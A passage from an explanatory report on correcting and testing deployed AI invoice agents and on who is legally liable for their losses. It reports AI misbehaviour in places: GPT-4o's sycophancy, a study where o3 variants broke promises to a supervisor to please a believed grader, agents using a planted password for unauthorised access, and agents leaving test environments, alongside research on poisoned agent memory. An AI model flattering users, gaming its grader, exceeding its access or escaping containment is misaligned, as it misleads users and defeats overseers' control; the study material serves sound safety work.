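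The clerk who approved the payment is also in the record. Whether the clerk shares the blame depends on what the approval screen showed. The clerk had a fair chance to object if it listed the $60 as a separate charge missing from the order, but almost none if it showed only a total of $1,260 and the word "matched". The log should therefore keep both the approval and a copy of what the clerk saw. It should also identify the version of the procedure in force, and the company needs a history of who changed each version and at whose request. Otherwise investigators can trace the error only as far as the policy editor, and they won't learn that the purchasing manager had a limit of $20 in mind.

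## Returning corrections to the deployed agent

The company has recovered the duplicate $1,200 and knows that its invoice reader sometimes reads a 3 as an 8 on scanned pages. A clerk told about this mistake would usually try not to repeat it, but the agent will keep making it unless someone changes the model, the text it receives or the software around it. Engineers call the path from a discovered error to a change in later behaviour a feedback loop.

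### Where to make the correction

The company can make a correction in seven places. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company of this size and leave out testing.

| Place | Time to take effect | Cases it reaches | How to undo it | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule outside the model | Hours to days | Every case that meets its condition | Switch it off | Holds up valid invoices |
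| Permissions | Minutes | Every action of one type | Restore the permission | Moves work to clerks |
| Prompt | Minutes | Potentially every run | Restore the old text | Changes unrelated decisions |
| Reference data | Minutes to days | Every run that looks up the item | Restore the old entry | Affects other users of the data |
| Agent's stored memory | Minutes | Runs that retrieve the entry | Delete it, though later entries may repeat it | Spreads a wrong lesson |
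| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Weeks | Potentially every run | Return to the earlier model | Weakens other behaviour |
| Report to the vendor | Weeks or months, if ever | All of the vendor's customers | Only the vendor can | Brings other changes with it |

A fixed rule works well for errors where someone can state the right behaviour exactly. For example, a program can hold any invoice with more than $20 of freight that is not on the order, whatever the model generates, but it can't determine whether a line marked "handling" counts as freight.

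Removing a permission is the quickest safe response to an expensive error that nobody yet understands. The company could require approval for every scanned invoice. Scans make up about 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly invoices, so reviewing them would cost up to $18,000 a month, and the company would soon want a narrower correction.

If the agent correctly followed wrong information, the company should fix the information. Changing "minor freight charges" to "freight charges of up to $20" in the written procedure also helps the clerks who use that procedure. If a fact applies to only one supplier, such as a cleaning firm that bills twice a month, the company can record it in the agent's memory after someone confirms it.

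A change to the prompt suits matters of judgment, such as when to ask a person about an unclear instruction. But the model may apply the new instruction where nobody intended it. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that was given a new prompt instruction to write a best estimate instead of leaving a value blank. Its test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and in 12 of the 13 tasks it newly failed, the right answer was an empty cell. An invoice agent with that instruction might invent missing order numbers.

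Prompts also tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) tracked instruction files for coding agents in 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, because maintainers almost never removed any. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, mostly because particular pairs conflict. If the company records which error prompted each instruction, someone can later delete the instruction and test whether the error comes back.

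Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce outputs that score well. Either makes sense for a frequent error that persists despite clear instructions, provided the company has many verified examples. But training for one task can weaken other behaviour. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of coding models, reinforcement learning tends to make a model stop following the constraints in its system prompt unless the training also covers them. In over half of the agent tasks, the model then received no reward because it broke such a constraint before anyone looked at its code.

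Only the vendor can repair a fault in the model or the product. The company's report to the vendor should include the trace and an example the vendor can reproduce. Since the company can't control when the vendor acts, it needs its own correction in the meantime.

### From one misread invoice to a new release

COSO recommends a remediation log that records each issue, its root cause, the corrective action and the results of follow-up tests. The entry for the duplicate payment would include the scan, the number the agent recorded (7781), the correct number (7731) and the version of the invoice reader.

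The engineer then saves the case as a regression test, which every new version of the agent must pass before release. The agent receives the scan again, in a copy of the systems that can't make payments, and passes if it puts the invoice on hold as a duplicate. A correction that worked only for this invoice would pass too, so the engineer adds variants with the 3 in other positions, with fainter scans and from other suppliers. The engineer also adds invoices that the agent should pay, such as a genuine invoice 7781 from the carton supplier, because otherwise an agent that held every scan would pass every test.

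*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests, drawn from core work and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests should check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, rather than changes in wording, because a model's wording will vary.

An agent's decisions vary between runs of the same test, so one run isn't enough. If the agent misreads a scan in 30% of attempts, the engineer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the rate is 10%, the engineer needs 29 runs.

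*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to tell a real decline from chance. Detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. Testing 50 scenarios would therefore take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000, at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping each test once the evidence was sufficient cut the number of runs by 78%. The invoice company can save more by testing only the reading step on stored scans.

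Requiring a perfect test score would block good versions of the agent. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each of 200 tests passes all of them in only 13% of attempts. *CASPER* (2026) supports tracking groups of similar cases, because single cases are too erratic and an overall average hides too much. The company could set separate limits for faint scans and new suppliers.

Suppose the vendor no longer offers the old invoice reader. The engineer makes one change, having the agent read each scanned number again from an enlarged image and hold the invoice if the two readings differ. If the engineer rewrote the prompt at the same time, nobody would know which change had helped, and the engineer couldn't reverse one without reversing the other.

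Next, the engineer runs the old and new versions on the 1,100 scans from the earlier search. The new version catches 24 of the 30 numbers that the old one misread, but it also holds 33 valid invoices. Clerks need to check only the invoices on which the versions disagree. Reviewing the 57 holds costs $342. At the earlier rate of 4 duplicates per 30 misreadings, the 24 corrections prevent about three duplicate payments, which would cost the company about $1,900 even if it later recovered half of the money. The change is worth making, although it holds more valid invoices than misread ones.

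Comparing the versions case by case matters because a correction often breaks something unrelated. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that received a series of corrections. One step fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. The corrections had not targeted any of the tasks they broke.

The company then releases the new version to a random fifth of the month's 3,000 scans, which limits any unforeseen harm to 600 invoices. Before the release, the owner sets conditions for returning to the old version, such as the agent holding more than 5% of scans. Clerks check the recorded numbers on all 600 invoices and on a random 600 that the old version processed. At two minutes each, the 1,200 checks take 40 hours and cost $1,800. The clerks find that the old version let through 12 misread numbers and the new version let through 3.

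### Twelve errors against three

Chance alone could produce a difference between two groups of 600, and Fisher's exact test measures how easily. If the second reading had no effect, the 15 errors would be scattered at random among the 1,200 invoices. The probability that exactly k of them fall in the new version's 600 is:

P(k) = C(15, k) × C(1185, 600 − k) ÷ C(1200, 600)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors gives 1.7%. A result equally lopsided in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 3.4%. By the usual 5% standard, the fall exceeds chance. Slightly smaller falls do not:

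| Errors in 600, old version | Errors in 600, new version | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.034 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.075 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.23 |

There is evidence that the correction worked, but it is weak because one more error would have changed the conclusion. The improvement could be from about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. A fall from 12 errors to 6 would not show that the correction had failed, because the company would need about 2,300 invoices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 2% to 1%.

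Running both versions in the same month avoids two weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons. If the company had compared this month with last month, a large supplier's switch from scans to electronic files could have produced the same fall. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better even if the correction does nothing. If a company tests many useless corrections, up to one in 40 will still appear to work by the 5% standard, and up to one in 40 will appear to do harm.

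Because the new version made 3 errors, against 12 for the old one, and held few invoices needlessly, the owner extends it to half of the scans and then to all of them, while clerks keep checking a sample. If the trial had gone badly, the company would have restored the old version and searched the 600 invoices for errors to correct.

A rollback limits the harm only if someone notices the problem quickly. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team reversed a vendor's update to its text-recognition software within 24 hours. But the team discovered the decline in accuracy through quarterly monitoring, so the software could have been misreading contracts for weeks.

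### Automatic repair

Software can now do much of this work. In *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) present FlowFixer, a system that diagnoses a failed run and changes the workflow. They tested it on the 307 failures from their earlier study of agent workflows and 136 new ones.

FlowFixer converts the run into a standard list of steps, and a language model writes testable statements about each step. For a travel planner, these might require that the itinerary isn't empty, that the planning step runs after the research step and that the trip stays within the user's budget. FlowFixer rates a step as more likely to be at fault if more of its statements fail and if it comes earlier in the run. It then selects one of 16 possible causes and looks up the matching repair strategy, such as adding explicit constraints to a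 badly designed prompt.

Before running a changed workflow, FlowFixer checks that its structure is valid and that the change fits the task, addresses the diagnosed cause and is reasonable in size. For example, one question-answering assistant crashed when users entered very long questions. FlowFixer's first patch added a step to check the input but left the next step connected to the old starting point, so FlowFixer rejected the patch before running it. The second patch connected the steps properly and worked. Of the workflows FlowFixer rejected at this stage, 99.7% did fail when run, and it caught 84.6% of the faulty workflows.

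| Method | Failures repaired | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, designed for ordinary software | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| ReCreate, the best rival at repair | 59.4% | 70.9% |
| FlowFixer | 71.3% | 84.4% |
| FlowFixer without feedback or records of past repairs | 41.7% | 55.1% |

The last row shows how much the system depends on its own history. The original 307 failures came from only ten workflows, so the records probably included earlier repairs of the same workflow. A company that has just launched its first agent would have no such records.

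In addition, "repaired" here means only that the changed workflow succeeded on the original test inputs. Ma and colleagues did not report whether it still handled other inputs correctly. An invoice agent that held every scan would count as repaired by that standard. FlowFixer could therefore draft a correction for the engineer, but the company would still need its own regression tests and a trial release.

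*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds such a test into the repair process. The system runs the agent on a set of development tasks, and a separate model describes the failures without seeing the agent's prompt or code. The system then generates one new version at a time and compares it with the current one, task by task. On a tool-use benchmark, it accepted a version that fixed 38 tasks and broke 4, but rejected one that fixed 42 and broke 28.

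Zhang also ran the system on web-browsing tasks with and without this comparison. The accepted versions broke 3.1% of previously successful tasks with the comparison and 14.8% without it. Some of that gap is built in, because the system rejects versions that break many tasks and Zhang measured breakage on the same tasks. On new tasks, the final agents scored about the same, 34.2% with the comparison and 35.0% without it. Zhang's results therefore support using the comparison to keep an agent's behaviour stable, but not to raise its average performance.

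### Agents that learn from their own runs

Some agents store records of past runs and retrieve similar ones when a new task arrives. They can learn quickly this way because no engineer has to change anything, but that also means people may not notice what the agents have learned.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four policies for what agents store in memory. The agents answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and identified network attacks. All four policies started with the same small set of examples.

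| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing, because an agent tends to copy what it did on a similar task, including its mistakes. The last row assumes a perfect reviewer, which no company has, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. The third policy is more realistic, but in the driving results it did worse than adding nothing.

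*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can return after someone deletes it, if the agent stores general rules as well as past runs. Suppose the invoice agent concludes that the carton supplier never sends duplicates, and skips the duplicate check on its next 40 invoices. A clerk deletes the rule, but the agent later reviews the 40 runs, none of which shows a problem, and draws the same conclusion again. To remove the error, the clerk would have to delete or correct the runs as well.

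Wang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. Agents that stored only records of their runs succeeded on 53.5% of tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules and 49.3% for agents that stored both. The best design succeeded on 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the guidance. The researchers also found that flawed rules were associated with similar flaws in later rules. This is consistent with the process they describe but doesn't prove it, since a difficult task could cause both.

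An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a task it completed successfully. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. The right answer was "N/A", and the program that wrote the agent's lessons had access to it. The resulting lesson advised the agent to answer "N/A" if no project qualified. On three related tasks where projects did qualify, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each. A later version withheld the answer from the lesson-writing program and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and the agent then succeeded in every attempt. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites other work in which accidental successes and evaluators' mistakes led to false memories.

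In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), storing only lessons that passed two separate checks raised the share of stored lessons that were correct from 80% to 96.5%, but discarded 18% of the correct lessons. When a wrong lesson was already in memory, correcting it worked better than removing it. *StateWise* (2026) reports a similar result, explaining that deleting a wrong record reduces the harm but leaves the agent without information it needs.

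The agent should also be able to check its memory against other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in an agent's memory. These records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. An invoice agent should therefore look up a supplier's current contract before it acts on a stored note about discounts.

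### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

A feedback loop can correct only the errors that someone detects. At the reporting rates assumed earlier (90% for underpayments and 10% for overpayments), a correction that prevented 30 underpayments but caused 60 overpayments would raise total errors from 100 to 130 while reducing complaints from 42 to 21. An automatic system that kept whichever version drew fewer complaints would keep the one with more errors.

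A related problem is that an agent trained on reviewers' decisions can learn their mistakes. Suppose clerks review 2,500 payments, of which 25 are wrong. They catch 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 1% of the valid ones. Of the 42 or so payments they reject, about 25 are valid, so most of the "reject" examples teach the agent to refuse valid payments. The seven or eight wrong payments they miss are labelled as correct. A second person should therefore confirm each rejection, and a sample of the approvals, before the company trains the agent on them.

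When training rewards approval, a model can learn to please people instead of being right. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with training based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

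OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, completing the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

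The trial release did not reveal the problem because, like the training, it mostly measured whether users liked the answers. A company that processes invoices would repeat the mistake if it trained its agent on clerks' approvals and then judged the new version by its approval rate. A higher rate might only mean that the agent had learned to write more convincing summaries. The company would get a better measure by having clerks process a random sample of invoices themselves, using the original documents.

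In a deeper form of this problem, a model learns to aim for its grader's approval. A model that aims to do the task well and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other's described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

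Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

These were experimental versions of an older model, and a company that fine-tunes an invoice agent would use far less training, so the percentages don't apply to its agent. But the experiment shows why good scores from the grader used in training are weak evidence that a correction worked. The company should test a fine-tuned agent with checks that weren't used in its training.

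### When a vendor's update undoes a correction

A correction that works with one model may fail with the next. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a specification that a new model may interpret differently, and recommends treating a change of model as a full release and retesting every prompt. The invoice agent might use separate prompts to read, match and summarise, and each could fail differently.

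A model upgrade can introduce errors even when it improves average performance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated each question 50 times per model to separate real changes from chance. In each of the three subjects tested, every upgrade made the model reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Even where the average score rose, the new model was reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. For the invoice agent, an upgrade that corrected 60 of the month's 100 errors and introduced 30 others would raise accuracy from 99.0% to 99.3%, but those 30 could include errors that the company had already fixed.

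Stored tests of past failures remain more dependable than predicting which cases an update will break and testing only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined easily computed signals, such as the model's confidence and how far its output had shifted between versions, but, as its title states, none works everywhere.

An agent's behaviour may change even when the model name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the vendor's systems as the cause, although chance variation could also explain a single failure. Running a few regression tests every day would help distinguish these causes.

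A company can often delay an update by specifying a fixed model version, but only until the vendor retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications dealt with retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches to a new model came after the old one had shut down. Only 40% of these late switches were repairs to a running product, so not all of the applications had visibly broken. Businesses may also plan better than volunteer projects. Longer notice seems to help: 89% of the switches were late for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

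Some of the failures were silent. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time its model was missing. An invoice agent with a similar flaw could report "no earlier payment found" whenever its duplicate search failed. Few projects were equipped to notice such problems, and only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

Where a company makes its corrections also affects how much work it takes to replace a retired model. In Kim's data, applications that relied only on prompts typically needed 6 new lines of code, while those with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the new model could not use the old training. A freight limit enforced by a separate program would need no change. The second reading of scanned numbers would also still run, but the company should check whether it is still useful. If the new model reads scans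 correctly the first time, the second reading only delays valid invoices.

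## Who is liable for loss an agent causes

Correcting the invoice agent prevents future errors but doesn't cover losses the agent has already caused. A supplier may refuse to return a duplicate payment, or a customer may lose money by relying on something a company's agent wrote. The agent can't bear these losses, so a person or company must.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and can bind them. A purchasing manager who signs an order for a company is its agent. The manager owes the company duties of loyalty and care, and people who lose money through the manager's negligence can sometimes sue the manager personally.

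An AI agent has no legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties that lets humans and companies own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The invoice agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless even if a court could issue one. It also owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't be negligent. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

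Courts took this view long before language models existed. In 1972, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had produced (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). In a textbook that courts have relied on, Sookman explains that a tool's user is ordinarily responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can make it harder to hold a company liable for the agent's errors than for an employee's. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. If a clerk carelessly gives a supplier false information, the company is liable. If an AI agent gives the same information, no employee was careless, and the supplier may have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

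The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company is liable for their actions as it is for those of its human staff. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing people with software.

### Contracts and mistaken payments

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Despite the name, the act doesn't make the program a legal agent. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if nobody at either company knew the terms.

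Suppose the carton supplier's billing agent offers a 2% discount if the company commits to buying 400 cartons a month for a year, and the invoice agent accepts. The company has probably agreed to buy 4,800 cartons for $14,112. A line in the invoice agent's prompt that forbids such deals may not help, because the supplier couldn't have known about it. Removing the agent's ability to send acceptances would have been safer.

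The act lets an individual undo a mistake they made while dealing with a company's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. A company whose own program makes the mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled them. Since a program knows nothing in the legal sense, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. He had not expected the other side to trade by mistake, so the court upheld the contracts. Those programs followed fixed rules, however, and a programmer's knowledge is a much poorer guide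 to why an agent built on a language model accepted a price.

Most of the invoice agent's errors raise simpler questions about debts and mistaken payments. In broad terms, and with differences between countries, the positions are these:

| What the agent does | Usual legal position | Does the company's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a valid invoice late or not at all | The company owes the debt, and perhaps interest | No |
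| Pays a supplier twice | The supplier must return the second payment | Rarely |
| Pays a fraudster posing as the supplier | The company still owes the supplier | Sometimes, because a court may ask who could best have prevented the fraud |
| Gives a customer false information | The customer may claim for negligence or under consumer law | Yes for negligence, often no under consumer law |

The right to recover a mistaken payment can take time to enforce. In 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some kept a total of about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for the bank two years later. People made the mistake, but the court's reasoning would be the same if an agent had made it.

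### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability for false information is harder to determine than liability for debts because negligence depends on how carefully the company behaved. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers before flying to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could claim the reduced fare after the trip. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and the airline refused the claim. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

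To succeed in the claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all of this. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but didn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another or check them against each other.

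The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That wording is the tribunal's, though it is widely quoted as the airline's. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

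The case is a weaker guide to liability for AI agents than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. Sookman notes that the tribunal gave little reason for finding the airline careless, partly because Air Canada had offered no information about its chatbot. An airline that described how it had trained and tested the system might have done better. Sookman later added that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI.

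A company that can show regression tests, monthly samples and a working stop rule would be much better placed than Air Canada to deny negligence. But the more careful the company is, the more often its customers would bear the cost of the remaining errors. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. However, Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

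### German courts on whose words they are

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that Google was directly responsible for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries (LG München I, 2026). In January, someone had searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam". Google's summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

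Google argued that it had only summarised other people's websites. The court disagreed because none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies, so the claim existed only in Google's summary. Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. The court also refused to apply German law's lenient rules for search engines. Those rules exist because people can't use the internet without search engines, whereas they can use it without the summaries.

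Google's lawyers added that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which the newspaper is liable even if the article corrects it. Finally, the court reasoned that the publisher harmed by the summary would have little protection if Google were not responsible, because it couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the claim.

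Some of the coverage omits the ruling's limits. It is an interim order to stop repeating the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts can grant such orders without proof of fault, but a victim who wants damages normally has to prove at least negligence. The court also did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained twice and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company was set to appeal.

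On 12 May 2026, the appeal court in Hamm ruled in a less famous case that is closer to the situation of a company that buys an agent. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, told visitors that the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed any specialist training.

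Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it, and that its training material contained nothing false about the doctors. The court still held Aesthetify liable, calling the chatbot a technical means of communication over which the company had sufficient control. As proof of that control, it cited the fact that the false answers stopped when Aesthetify had a new prompt instruction and a keyword filter installed after the complaint. It also held the company responsible for its contractor. The court added that even under a standard of reasonable care, Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and tested how the chatbot answered. It ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims and pay €260 in costs, and allowed a further appeal.

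DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), sees the Hamm ruling and *Moffatt* as signs that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The firm knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. The Hamm order is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper describes the court as holding the doctors responsible.

In the Hamm reasoning, the company's correction of its agent became evidence of control, but leaving a known error in place would be much more damaging evidence. US evidence rules generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, though they allow it as proof of control if the company denies having any.

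German courts don't all agree. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a convergence, citing decisions from Munich and Hamm and similar reasoning in Frankfurt and Hamburg. But on 1 June 2026, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. This disagreement matters a good deal to Google but less to the invoice company, because the company's agent writes about the company's own business, as Aesthetify's chatbot did. If the agent misread an invoice and told a credit agency that the carton supplier was running a billing scam, the company would have trouble presenting that as someone else's statement.

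### When the agent acts

These cases concern statements. The most important decision so far on an agent's actions is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit issued on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's web browser includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon for its user. After telling Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. A lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban.

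The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court read "whoever" as a person and treated the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

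The court stressed that it was not creating new rules for AI agents. The result might be different for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of use as a contract. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and didn't rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer. The decision also doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes a loss. No court appears to have ruled yet on a wrong payment by an agent built on a language model.

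If the user is the one who accesses a website, the invoice company could be sued for sending its agent into a supplier's portal against the supplier's terms, even if the developer is not.

Hacking law is harder to apply when nobody told the agent to access a system. Suppose the invoice agent finds the password to a supplier's portal in an old email and logs in to settle a discrepancy. Kaya and colleagues saw agents use a planted password this way in a small share of trials. The company asked only for the discrepancy to be settled, so it may not have intended the access, and the agent can't have intent in the legal sense.

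Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described this problem to a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ohm doesn't regard agents' actions as independent of their creators. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, so criminal charges and civil claims under it may both fail. The supplier could still sue for breach of contract or negligence, which don't depend on that kind of intent.

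### AB 316 and the Federal Trade Commission

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026.

The statute lets defendants raise "any other affirmative defense" and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Suppose a company's refund agent wrongly tells a customer that the return period is 60 days, and the customer loses $500. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent made the error on its own. It can still argue that the customer would have missed the real deadline anyway, that no reasonable test would have revealed the error, or that a faulty update from the vendor helped cause it. If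 the vendor is 30% at fault, California law generally still lets the customer collect the full financial loss from the company, which must then seek $150 from the vendor.

An early version of the bill contained only the ban. Two business groups objected that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The final text protects the three kinds of evidence the groups named. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the banned argument, and supporters acknowledged that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case.

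AB 316 therefore changes less than its wording suggests. It bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but still lets them make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The statute's main use may be to stop a developer and a deployer from both blaming the software, since each can now blame only the other, the claimant or some other cause.

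Federal regulators have taken a similar line without new legislation. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks regulators should apply existing consumer-protection and product-liability law before anyone asks for new powers.

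The comparison works best when the agent did what someone told it to do, but nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database. This difference hardly matters for deceptive statements to consumers, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It matters more for unauthorised actions, where the question is whether the company gave the agent too much power.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Remarks at a conference are not binding, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in calling this a de facto federal standard that will require companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised what. A company under investigation would still want such logs. In late September, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, partly over incidents in which agents left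 their test environments.

### What the new European rules cover

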